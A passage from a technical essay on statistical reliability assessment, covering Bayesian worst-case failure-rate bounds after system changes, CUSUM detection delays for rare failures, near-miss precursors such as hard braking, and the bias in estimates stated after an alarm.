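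These worst-case figures are not cautious in every respect. With the nearly flat gamma prior from the first section, the posterior mean after 1 million clean hours would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 35 times the BIPP bound. Nearly all of that difference comes from the assessor's initial 88% belief that the rate was below 10⁻⁸.

BIPP also gives a lower bound, which matters for events that the operator wants, such as finishing a difficult one-off task. Here the worst prior puts θ1 at a rate of zero, θ3 at rates so high that the clean record rules them out, and θ2 at one edge of the middle band. The bound is the smaller of two values:

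ε1e^(−ε1t)θ2 / (θ1 + e^(−ε1t)θ2) and ε2e^(−ε2t)θ2 / (θ1 + e^(−ε2t)θ2)

The paper's condition for choosing between them has its inequality reversed, so it selects the larger value. After 1 million clean hours in the example, the correct lower bound is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the printed condition gives 9.3 × 10⁻⁹. When the event is wanted, this error makes success look more likely than the beliefs support.

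### Why the bound cannot register a rise

While no failure occurs, the upper bound changes only with t. It falls throughout the first two stages and continues to fall slightly in the third, so it cannot reflect a rise in the rate. Suppose the vehicle has cleaned for 10 million hours without damage, and a worn part then raises the true rate to 10⁻⁶ per hour. There is still a 90% chance that the next 100,000 hours will pass without damage. If they do, the bound will end that period slightly below 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, although the true rate is more than 60 times higher.

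Zhao and colleagues describe the BIPP interval as robust, meaning that it contains the true rate. Their theorem shows only that the interval contains the posterior means of all priors that fit the assessor's bands, assuming the rate has stayed constant. The iCPD method does not help, because it recalibrates the IPSP estimator and needs a series of events to date a change. BIPP also has no formula for a record that includes a failure, so after a failure the assessor has to state new beliefs.

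An assessor who uses BIPP must therefore learn about a change from something other than the failure record, such as an inspection, a release note or a more frequent minor fault. The later work from City addresses how much of the old evidence still counts once the assessor knows that something has changed.

### A replacement that is probably better

Under IEC 61508, experience in service counts as evidence only if it concerns an identical system used under identical conditions, which amounts to a full reset at every change. Other rules are more lenient. The US Food and Drug Administration simplifies approval for a medical device substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as it was before. Littlewood and colleagues observed that nobody had worked out what such arguments imply for a reliability estimate.

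The assessor expresses the argument as a single belief that, with probability c, the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. The assessor also states what they know about the old system, for example 99% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The theorem gives the new system's highest posterior mean failure probability after it has passed n tests, over every joint prior for the two systems that fits these beliefs.

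With c at 90%, the worst-case mean is 0.11 before any testing, because the worst case assigns all of the doubt to a new system that fails every time. The mean falls to 1.04 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean tests and to 1.00 in 1,000 after 10,000. It can never fall below the figure the assessor stated for the old system, even if the assessor is certain of the improvement, because "no worse" includes "equally good" and "at most 1 in 1,000" includes exactly 1 in 1,000.

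A stronger claim requires a belief about lower values. Some protection software is simple enough that an assessor can assign a non-negligible probability to it having no faults. If the assessor above also believed with 50% probability that the old system was fault-free, the worst-case mean after 10,000 clean tests of the new system would be 27 times lower, at 0.037 in 1,000.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that a common shortcut can be too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, expecting this to be conservative. A power prior with a = 1 also uses the old distribution this way. Suppose that the old system's failure probability has a beta distribution with a mean of about 1 in 1,000 (parameters 0.9 and 900). After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, the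 shortcut gives a mean of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high.

An improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. If the old system failed once in 100 demands, 100,000 tests would almost certainly have exposed it. A replacement that fails once in 30,000 demands has a much larger chance of passing them all. The shortcut ignores this possibility, so pooling an old record with a new one can be optimistic even when the change was certainly an improvement.

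### Claims of improvement and a paradox

Salako and colleagues (2021) examine how confident an assessor can be that the new version meets a required bound. They also count the clean runs of both versions directly. The versions can be two systems, or one system in two environments, such as a driverless car that moves to another city. The assessor again needs a probability, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one, along with the 90% belief that each version has reached the engineering goal ε.

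The worst-case confidence has a closed form. For the earlier values of p and ε, φ = 95%, and n clean runs of the old version but none of the new one, it is approximately

0.85e^(−εn) / (0.85e^(−εn) + 0.05 + 0.05e^(−pn))

| Clean runs of the old version | Worst-case confidence in the new version |
|---|---|
| A few | 89.5% |
| 100 million | 92.5% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 50 billion | 10% |

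The old version's record of clean runs helps up to 460 million runs. With a record of that length, the assessor needs only about 17 million clean runs of the new version to reach 95% confidence in it, compared with 75.5 million without the old record. Beyond 460 million, each further clean run of the old version lowers confidence in the new one.

The fall comes from the constant 0.05 in the formula, which is the probability the worst prior gives to the case where the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the requirement. This is consistent with the stated beliefs because φ is an average over the old version's possible failure probabilities. Billions of clean runs make it likely that the old version was almost perfect, and under this prior, whenever the old version is almost perfect, the new one misses the requirement.

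Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody holds such a belief. They reply that nothing in the assessor's statements excluded it. If the worst case seems absurd, the assessor may have left out something they knew or made a mistake in turning evidence into beliefs, or the prior may be an extreme version of a plausible one and have to stay. The logic is fair, but it means practitioners need an expert to judge whether a surprising result is a warning or an artefact.

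### Improvement whatever the old value

The remedy is a more specific belief: with probability φ, the new version is no worse than the old one whatever the old version's failure probability, instead of only on average. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) call this unconditional improvement in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Under this belief, learning that the old version was excellent gives no reason to doubt the new one.

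Some changes support this belief by construction. If engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would have failed too. The new failure probability therefore cannot be higher, whatever the old one was. The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, covers errors in the design or the analysis. A replacement built by a different team with better methods supports only the weaker belief, because it may still be worse than an old system that was unusually good.

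Under unconditional improvement, worst-case confidence in the example rises steadily with the old record. The theorem gives its limit as the old record grows without end. After m clean runs of the new version, the limit is

φ(1 − ε)ᵐ / (φ(1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵐ)

Before the new version has run, this is φ, so if φ is 95%, the assessor can have 95% confidence in the new version. The formula is the same as for a single system, with φ replacing the 90% belief in the engineering goal. In this example, even an endless clean record of the old version therefore gives the same confidence as 75.5 million clean runs of the new one. Reaching 99% confidence would still take about 167 million clean runs of the new version, compared with 242 million without the old record.

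The theorem covers only that limit. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues left the full solution for a finite record to later work, along with changes made for reasons other than safety. A developer who alters a system to make it faster can't automatically assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

### When a good test record lowers confidence

All these results assume that demands succeed or fail independently. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor is not quite sure of that. Successes, like failures, can cluster, for example when the tests are too easy or when the program that checks the results misses failures.

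Their model has two numbers: the failure probability x, and the probability r that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n clean tests is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − r)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

If r equals x, the tests are independent and this probability becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. If r is 1, the system either fails every test or passes every test, so the probability is 1 − x for any n, and clean tests after the first add no evidence.

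The table shows the results of their theorem for a required bound of 1 in 10,000, a target that assessors used for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the United Kingdom. The prior for the failure probability is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10,000, which has a mean of 1 in 10,000. In the last column, the assessor assigns a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated.

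| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Worst-case confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% | 17% |

Confidence peaks at about 83% and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows. Independent tests of even a good system would eventually produce a failure, so a very long clean record is evidence that the tests could not have revealed one. Salako and Zhao prove that the worst-case confidence always ends at zero if the assessor allows any probability of positive correlation between tests. Negative correlation, where a failure makes the next test more likely to succeed, has no noticeable effect on a clean record.

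The fall means that the tests can no longer distinguish a system that meets the bound from one that narrowly misses it, not that the system has probably become dangerous. When the record is long, the worst prior places the 5% on failure probabilities between 1.00 and 1.15 in 10,000, just outside the requirement. Relaxing the bound to 1.2 in 10,000 does not help, because the worst case then moves to just above the new bound. An assessor has to reduce the 5% itself, for example by planting known faults to check that the tests detect them.

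The model keeps x and r fixed throughout the record, so it cannot represent software updates that remove or add faults, as Salako and Zhao say.

### Whether to restart the count after a fix

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that a system will handle its next m demands without failing, for any number of bands and any number of past failures. Unlike the confidence in the correlated tests, this lowest probability always rises with more failure-free demands.

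With a uniform prior (all failure probabilities equally likely) and k clean (failure-free) demands, the probability of passing the next m is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). For 46 future demands and a required probability of 99.01%, the system needs 4,602 clean demands. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three bands (below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴). In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the system needs 46,861 clean demands. About nine-tenths of that requirement comes from no longer assuming the prior's shape within the bands.

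They also return to a case that Littlewood and Wright studied in 1997, in which a system fails during acceptance testing and the developers fix the fault. With the uniform prior, keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the fix achieved nothing is more cautious than restarting the count, even though restarting discards all the earlier successes. Keeping the record requires 9,229 demands in total. The failure must have come by demand 4,602, when testing would otherwise have ended, so at least 4,627 demands remain, more than the 4,602 that a restart requires.

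The worst-case figures change this conclusion. With one failure, the total required is 52,320 demands if the record is kept, while a restart requires 46,861 demands after the failure. If the system fails at demand 1,000, keeping the record leaves 51,320 more demands, which is stricter than a restart. If it fails at demand 40,000, keeping the record leaves only 12,320, and a restart is much stricter. The two policies are equally strict if the failure occurs at demand 5,459. The more conservative policy therefore depends on the prior and on when the failure occurred.

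The choice of bands can also matter more than the data. If the middle band ended at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a single failure would make the 99.01% claim impossible to support, no matter how many failure-free demands followed.

### The objection that "probably no worse" needed the proof

After a change, the operator wants to know whether the system is still as safe as before. An assessor who starts out 95% confident that it is as safe seems to have assumed the answer. Under the formula for unconditional improvement, if the old record is very long and the new version has not yet run, the final confidence is φ, the same confidence the assessor started with.

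Littlewood and colleagues reply that engineers and regulators already rely on such beliefs, usually without stating them. Writing down a probability makes the assumption explicit and shows how much the conclusion depends on it. They also suggest sources of evidence, including how often earlier fixes made matters worse, whether the new design only adds checks to the old one, and formal analysis of both programs. For ordinary bug fixing, they propose c = 50% as a cautious default, since programmers succeed more often than they do harm. But they know of no one who has put a number on the belief in practice, and they say the values in their examples are arbitrary.

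Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much testing the new version can get. In the example with a bound of 1 in 1,000, lowering c from 90% to 50% raises the worst-case mean before testing from 0.11 to 0.51. After 1,000 clean tests, the same reduction raises it only from 1.04 to 1.29 in 1,000. By then the result depends mostly on the tests, so a wrong guess about c changes it little. For a requirement of 10⁻⁸, a comparable amount of testing would take 100 million runs. With far fewer runs, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the belief, and the objection stands.

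Historical evidence can only partly support the belief. If 59 comparable changes had all left safety no worse, an assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such changes do harm. Collecting 59 changes is much easier than collecting 100 million runs, but someone must first establish that none of the 59 increased a failure probability too small to measure, which is the original problem again. The history is therefore most reliable for faults common enough to count, and the assessor has to assume that rare failures follow the same pattern.

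Such an assumption can be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused the inertial platform of Ariane 4, believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. The theorems of Littlewood and colleagues also apply to a change of environment, so an assessor who had given that belief a high value of c would have obtained a rigorous bound from a false premise.

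The belief that the system is no worse also requires a known change that someone intended as an improvement, or at least judged harmless. A worn sensor or a cyberattack gives no grounds for that belief and may go unnoticed. Where such changes are possible, the old evidence is safe to keep only while some other observation, more frequent than the failure itself, shows that the system is still in the condition that produced the evidence.

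## How soon a rise in a rare failure rate can be detected

If nothing else reveals an unannounced change, the operator has to detect it from the failures themselves. How long this takes depends on how much information each mile or hour of operation provides about the failure rate.

### The information rate and the delay

After a rise from λ0 to λ1, failures arrive at rate λ1. Each one adds ln(λ1/λ0) to the CUSUM's sum and each unit of exposure subtracts λ1 − λ0, so the evidence for the new rate grows on average by

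I = λ1 ln(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0)

per unit of exposure. This is the information rate, which statisticians know as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions.

Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give a lower limit on the delay that goes back to Lorden. If false alarms are at least γ observations apart on average, the average delay cannot be much shorter than ln(γ) divided by the information per observation. CUSUM reaches this limit as γ becomes large. In a failure record, each gap between failures is one observation, so γ is the expected number of failures between false alarms. Measured in exposure, the delay is

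delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

Suppose a failure occurs once per 100 million miles and the rate doubles. With γ = 100, the operator accepts one false alarm per 10 billion miles. The information rate is 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.386 per 100 million miles. Dividing ln 100 = 4.61 by this rate gives a delay of about 1.2 billion miles, during which the system fails about 24 times. If the rate instead rises tenfold, the information rate is 14.0 per 100 million miles, and the delay is 33 million miles, during which the system fails about three times.

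Multiplying the delay by λ1 gives the expected number of failures before the alarm:

failures ≈ ln(γ) / (ln ρ − 1 + 1/ρ), where ρ = λ1/λ0

The number of failures needed to detect a doubling does not depend on the old rate. It is about 24 whether the system used to fail once per 100 million miles or once per 100 hours. When failures are rarer, that many take longer to accumulate. A larger fleet shortens the wait but does not prevent any of the failures.

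Small rises take much longer to detect than large ones. When ρ is close to 1, the information rate is approximately λ0(ρ − 1)²/2, so halving the size of the rise quadruples the delay. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) likewise describes CUSUM's average delay as inversely proportional to the information number.

### Where the formula is rough

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very far apart. The table compares it with an exact calculation for a CUSUM that is tuned to the actual new rate and whose sum is zero when the rate rises. The old rate is 1 failure per 100 million miles, and false alarms are 10 billion miles apart on average. At the old rate, that distance would include an average of 100 failures, which is not enough for the formula to be accurate.

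| Size of the rise | Delay from the formula, in million miles | Exact average delay, in million miles | Failures before the alarm, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4,300 | 1,500 | 23 |
| 2 times | 1,200 | 670 | 13.5 |
| 3 times | 360 | 280 | 8.3 |
| 5 times | 114 | 113 | 5.7 |
| 10 times | 33 | 41 | 4.1 |

When the failure rate doubles, the formula overestimates the delay by almost a factor of two. It uses ln γ, or 4.6, as the alarm threshold, but a threshold of 3.3 is enough to keep false alarms 10 billion miles apart. For a 10% rise, the formula gives a delay of 95 billion miles. That cannot be right, because the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 10 billion miles even if the rate had not changed.

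The formula gives a slightly low value for a tenfold rise. Each failure adds 2.3 to the sum, a large step compared with the required threshold of 5.8. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson note that a CUSUM for a rise crosses its threshold by a jump and may overshoot it, while a CUSUM for a fall crosses continuously. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes his 1970 result that a random walk's average overshoot is at most the mean square of its positive steps divided by its mean step. For the tenfold rise, this bound is 1.9, a third of the threshold.

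Both calculations also assume that the operator knows the old rate. Wang and Xie justify this by saying that data from before the change are usually abundant, which is seldom true of rare failures. A billion miles at the old rate would produce about ten failures, but ten failures are also compatible with a true rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles. If that were the true rate, the CUSUM designed to detect a doubling would raise a false alarm every 1.6 billion miles on average, instead of every 10 billion.

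Not knowing the new rate matters less if the rise is large. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling of the failure rate would detect a tenfold rise after about six failures and 60 million miles, compared with four failures and 41 million miles for one tuned to a tenfold rise. The operator can therefore tune the CUSUM to the smallest rise that matters.

Accepting more false alarms also shortens the delay. If the operator tolerates one false alarm per billion miles instead of one per 10 billion, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about 240 million miles and five failures. However, detection always requires at least one failure after the rate rises. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which adapts the method to patients who join a study over time, points out that the sum can increase only when a failure occurs.

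### Changes that do not last

The delay formula assumes that the new rate persists, so evidence keeps accumulating until the alarm. If the rate soon returns to normal, waiting longer does not help. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes* (Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar, 2025) examines how large such a temporary change must be for any method to detect it.

Their simplest case has a baseline of B events per unit of time. At time 1, the rate jumps by A, and the excess then fades exponentially, falling by a factor of e in each unit of time. They prove that if A is much smaller than √B, no method can detect the jump noticeably better than a coin toss. A Poisson count with mean B has a standard deviation of √B, so chance variation hides the few extra events. With a baseline of 10,000 events a day, the standard deviation is 100. A burst that adds about 20 events and fades within a day is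 too small to detect, while one that adds 1,000 is easy to find, even though it raises the rate by only 10%.

They also prove that an operator can detect a jump much larger than √B without knowing the baseline, which may itself rise or fall smoothly. Their method uses the events in a short window to forecast how many will occur in the next, and it reports a change if the actual number differs from the forecast by more than a threshold. If the baseline is steady, the forecast is the previous count. Otherwise, the method fits a polynomial to the recent past and extends it forwards.

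A better algorithm cannot overcome this limit, because the limit comes from what the data contain. But some changes are missed for other reasons. iCPD missed the short-lived rise because of its trigger, even though the rise was clear in the data, adding about 40 events to a stretch with a standard deviation of 4.6.

Brandenberger and colleagues work with large baselines, as in epidemics, where thousands of infections occur. For rare failures, the limit on detection can be calculated directly. Suppose the rate doubles from 1 to 2 failures per 100 million miles, but only for 50 million miles. The expected number of failures in that stretch rises from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of seeing none drops from 61% to 37%. Even if an analyst knew exactly which stretch to examine and thought a doubling as likely as not, they could correctly tell whether it had happened only 62% of the time. An analyst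 who didn't know the stretch would do worse.

A lasting rise can be smaller and still be detected, because the extra failures accumulate. Over an exposure s, a rise by a factor ρ adds an average of (ρ − 1)λ0s failures, while the standard deviation of the count at the old rate is √(λ0s). The extra failures exceed one standard deviation once s is greater than 1/[λ0(ρ − 1)²], which is 100 million miles for the doubling. For small rises, the delay formula gives approximately this exposure multiplied by 2 ln(γ), a factor that keeps false alarms rare.

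### Monitoring near misses instead

One way to detect a rise sooner is to monitor something more frequent than the failure itself. Traffic engineers have done this for decades. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for counting traffic conflicts by eye. It reasoned that conflicts are far more frequent than crashes and that places with many conflicts tend to have many crashes. Researchers now use automatic measures such as time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed.

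Suppose that a warning event, such as a near miss, happens once per million miles, 100 times as often as the accident in the example, and that both rates double. With γ = 100 warning events, the formula gives a delay of 12 million miles instead of 1.2 billion. The alarm still takes 24 events, but they are near misses instead of accidents.

This comparison is too favourable to the warning event, because 100 warning events take only 100 million miles. To keep false alarms 10 billion miles apart, γ must be 10,000. The formula then gives a detection delay of 24 million miles, or 48 warning events, while the exact averages are about 18 million miles and 37 events. The exact delay for accidents is 670 million miles, which is still nearly 40 times as long. At the doubled accident rate, the chance of no accident in 18 million miles is about 70%, so the operator would usually learn of the problem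 before anyone is hurt.

All of this depends on the accident rate doubling when the warning rate doubles. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely warnings and accidents are related by comparing hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had higher crash rates, after adjustment for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. One freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for California freeways.

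Their regression relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate. The relationship is statistically clear but weak, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, a segment with twice as much hard braking as an otherwise similar segment has a crash rate only 17% higher in Virginia and 1.4% higher in California. The true relationship may be stronger, because the braking data cover a single month and random variation in them would make both figures too low. Even so, an operator who saw hard braking double could not conclude that the crash rate had doubled.

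Li and colleagues also compare different places rather than one place before and after a change. They acknowledge that the braking data are recent while the crashes are from earlier years, so the relationship can reflect only stable factors such as road layout and local driving habits, not a sudden change in a vehicle or its software.

*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a comparison of hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. Intersections with more hard braking tended to have more crashes, especially when the braking occurred more than 400 feet before the stop line. This supports using hard braking to decide which intersections to fix, but it does not show that a rise in hard braking at one intersection predicts a rise in crashes there.

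### Extrapolating from the severity of near misses

A vehicle that stops with 0.2 seconds to spare has come much closer to a crash than one with 1.4 seconds to spare, but a count of near misses treats them the same. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, extreme observations, uses this difference. The analyst records how close each near miss came to a collision, fits a distribution to the most severe ones, and extends it to the point where the vehicles touch. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the generalised Pareto distribution for this and cites earlier studies in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequency better than regression did.

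If x is the number of seconds by which a conflict goes beyond a chosen severity limit, the distribution gives

Pr(more than x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. Suppose that the analyst counts every conflict with less than 1.5 seconds to collision, so a crash corresponds to x = 1.5, and that σ is 0.2 seconds. With ξ near zero, about one conflict in 1,800 ends in a crash. With ξ = 0.1 it is one in 270, and with ξ = −0.1 it is one in a million. The data have to determine ξ very precisely, because a small error changes the predicted crash rate by a factor of hundreds.

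*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied an extreme value model to sensor data from Waymo's driverless cars and compared its predictions with the number of near misses at several levels of severity. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones, and some observed counts were outside its confidence intervals. Errors that grow with severity cast doubt on extrapolating to crashes, which are more severe than near misses. The test also used only near misses, so it could not show whether the predicted crash rate was right.

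### When the ratio of near misses to accidents changes

The accident rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability q that a near miss becomes an accident. Here a near miss means any dangerous situation, whether or not it ends in an accident. A detector that counts near misses can detect changes in their rate but not changes in q. If worn brakes double q from 1% to 2%, the accident rate doubles, but the detector would not detect the increase because the number of near misses stays the same.

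*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) objects to methods that assume a fixed ratio of accidents to near misses, because it is difficult to ensure that the ratio stays stable. Li and colleagues' data show how much it can vary. Their published averages imply about 600 hard-braking events per crash on California's freeways and 4,000 on its local roads. On highways with ordinary intersections, the figure is about 3,200 in California but only 300 in Virginia. Rounding in the published rates could explain only part of this tenfold difference between roads of the same type.

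A new technology can shift the ratio between hard braking and crashes by changing how often vehicles brake hard. In a study that *Measuring Braking Behavior* cites, a system of connected vehicles reduced hard braking at intersections by nearly 50% when every vehicle used it. If smoother driving prevents minor conflicts but not the errors that cause crashes, hard braking will fall by more than crashes do, and a detector that uses the old ratio will overstate the improvement. A cautious software version might instead brake hard more often and crash less, so the detector would raise an alarm about a safer system.

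Extreme value methods address part of the objection because they also measure how close near misses come to a collision. If worn brakes leave less distance between vehicles, times to collision get shorter and the predicted crash rate rises before a crash occurs. But some accidents have no near-miss stage that the vehicle can record. A driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake, so its log of hard braking does not show the danger.

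Checking that q has stayed the same is as slow as detecting a rise in the accident rate directly. If q doubles while the rate of near misses stays steady, only the accident rate changes, and a CUSUM on accidents still takes 670 million miles to detect it. An operator therefore needs a reason, independent of the accident count, to believe that q is stable. Li and colleagues cite two tests that Guo and colleagues proposed for near crashes: near crashes should have a similar causal mechanism to crashes, and the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated. The causal test matters more after a change, because a correlation from before the change may no longer hold.

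The causal link is clearest when the design creates it. If a machine has two separate brake circuits and an accident requires both to fail, the failure of one circuit is a step towards an accident. The operator can count these failures and respond to a rise while the other circuit still works. The operator gets no such warning if a shared cause, such as contaminated brake fluid, disables both circuits at once.

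### Which failures a detector can protect against

A detector's ability to protect people depends mainly on whether the operator can tolerate the failures that occur before the alarm. If the failure rate doubles, a detector set to allow one false alarm per 10 billion miles needs about 13 failures to raise the alarm. If these are failed web requests or lost sensor readings, they do little harm, and the detector prevents most of the harm that would have followed. The same is true if they are near misses with a reliable causal link to the accident.

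The benefit of detecting a rise also depends on how much farther the fleet will drive. If the fleet in the example will drive another 10 billion miles, an undetected doubling of the accident rate will cause 100 extra accidents. A CUSUM on the accidents would raise the alarm after about seven of these on average, and the operator could prevent the other 93 by fixing the cause. If the operator will retire the fleet after another 500 million miles, the doubling will cause only five extra accidents, and the alarm will usually come too late to prevent any.

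A detector that counts only failures cannot protect against a failure that must never happen, such as catastrophic damage to a reactor, because its first evidence of a rise is the accident it was supposed to prevent. It also usually misses a brief rise in the rate of a rare failure, because the rise ends before enough failures have occurred to reveal it. In these cases the failure record is useful mainly to investigators afterwards, and a detector can protect people only if it counts precursors that remain causally linked to the accident after the change.

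## How far the confidence stated after a reset can be trusted

An assessor who resets an estimate after a change removes data that may mislead, but is left with a short record. If an alarm prompted the reset, that record also starts with an unusual run of events. The short length and the unusual start both affect how much confidence the assessor can state afterwards.

### What a reset costs

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a particular kind of failure. The 3/t rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per 100 million miles. If the assessor suspects that the rate changed 5 million miles ago and discards the earlier data, the bound rises twentyfold, to 3 per 5 million miles (60 per 100 million), even though no failure has occurred.

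An assessor who is unsure whether the rate changed can average the two cases. Let c be the posterior probability that the rate moved to a new, unknown value 5 million miles ago. If it did, only the last 5 million miles count, and the probability that the current rate exceeds u per million miles is e^(−5u). If it did not, that probability is e^(−100u). The average is

Pr(rate > u) = c e^(−5u) + (1 − c) e^(−100u)

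and the bound is the u at which it equals 0.05. With c at 30%, the second term is negligible, so e^(−5u) = 0.05/0.3 = 1/6. This gives u = ln(6)/5 = 0.358 per million miles, or about 36 per 100 million.

| Probability that the rate changed | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 30% | 36 |
| 50% | 46 |
| 100% | 60 |

The 95% bound barely moves while the doubt c is well below 5% and climbs steeply after that, because the bound ignores only the worst 5% of the distribution. The posterior mean rises less sharply. At c = 30% it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 per 100 million miles, compared with 1 before the doubt arose.

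A doubt of 30% has to come from something other than the clean record, such as an inspection or an increase in near misses, because miles without a failure are evidence against a rise. Further clean miles reduce the doubt. In the example, another 27 million would lower c to 8% and bring the bound back to 3 per 100 million. After a full reset, the same recovery would take another 95 million miles.

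These figures are for an assessor who knows nothing about the rate after the change. If engineering evidence supported a prior equivalent to 20 million clean miles for the changed system, the bound after a full reset would be 12 per 100 million miles instead of 60.

### Estimates from the run that raised the alarm

Failures that trigger an alarm are a biased sample because the detector reacts only when failures come close together. The CUSUM in the earlier example, which compares rates of 1 and 3 failures per 1,000 hours and has a threshold of 4, shows how large the bias can be. After n failures in the t thousand hours since the sum was last zero, the sum is n ln 3 − 2t. An alarm requires a sum of at least 4, which sets a minimum for the estimate n/t.

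| Failures since the sum was last zero | Longest run that raises an alarm, in hours | Lowest possible estimate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 197 | 20.3 |
| 6 | 1,296 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2,394 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3,493 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 8,986 | 2.2 |

The estimate at the alarm is above 1.82 whatever the true rate. It is above 3 whenever the run contains nine failures or fewer. If the rate rises to 3, the alarm comes after about eight failures on average, so most estimates at the alarm are too high.

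The sum is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and at the alarm it lies between 4 and 5.1, so every run that triggers the alarm is between 55 and 164 times as probable at a rate of 3 as at a rate of 1. Because this ratio varies so little, the pattern of failures in the run does little to distinguish a false alarm from a real rise.

Resetting after a quiet spell has the opposite bias: it makes the failure rate look too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose the operator uses the same two rates and threshold to detect a fall from 3 to 1 failures per 1,000 hours. Each 1,000 hours adds 2 to the sum and each failure subtracts 1.10, so 2,000 hours without a failure raise the alarm. An assessor who resets to the start of that spell gets a 95% upper bound of 1.5 per 1,000 hours. If the alarm is false, the true rate is still 3, twice the bound. The 95% bound stays below 2.3 however many failures the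 run contains, so it is wrong after every false alarm. At a rate of 3, this detector raises a false alarm about once in 56,000 hours.

Statisticians who study finished records have the same problem. *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) explains that testing a change on the same data used to find it biases the test and can make the change look more significant than it is. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) warns that such inferences can be "clearly invalid".

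The estimated date is biased too. Wu (2004), in *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure*, derived a formula for the bias of the last zero as an estimate of the change point, assuming a real change, a long record before it and a high threshold. For a safety claim, the new rate matters more than the date. *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* similarly notes that earlier work mostly gave confidence statements for the location of a change, while later analyses often depend on the size of the change.

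### Confidence sets that allow for the alarm

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) presents a method for stating confidence after any detector raises an alarm. The method finds a set of possible dates for the change, then uses those dates to calculate a range for the new rate.

Most detectors, including CUSUM, eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. For such a detector, no set of dates up to the alarm can be guaranteed to contain the true change point with a probability of, say, 90%, because when the alarm is false, the change has not happened yet and its date cannot be in the set. The set can instead carry a conditional guarantee that, if the alarm comes after the change, it contains the true date with at least the stated probability.

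The method tests every candidate date t. If the change really came at t, the observations before t should look like the old distribution and those from t onwards like the new one. When both distributions are known, the test looks for the stretch that contradicts this most strongly, either a stretch ending just before t that fits the new distribution better or one starting at t that fits the old one better. The likelihood ratio for that stretch is M. The date stays in the set if

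M < 2/(α r)

where 1 − α is the required confidence and r is the probability that the detector would have reached t without a false alarm. The operator estimates r by running the detector on simulated data from the old distribution. If the system has already run for as long as the average time between false alarms, r for a CUSUM is about 37%. For 90% confidence, this raises the limit from 20 to 54, so more dates stay in the set.

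The six gaps between failures in the CUSUM example are 300, 200, 400, 250, 150 and 100 hours. The data give the least support to a change just before the last gap. That date assigns the first five gaps to the old failure rate, but they are 18 times as probable at the new one. Because 18 is below the limit of 20, even this date stays in the 90% set, and so do the other five. The operator can therefore learn almost nothing from the alarm about which failures came after the change.

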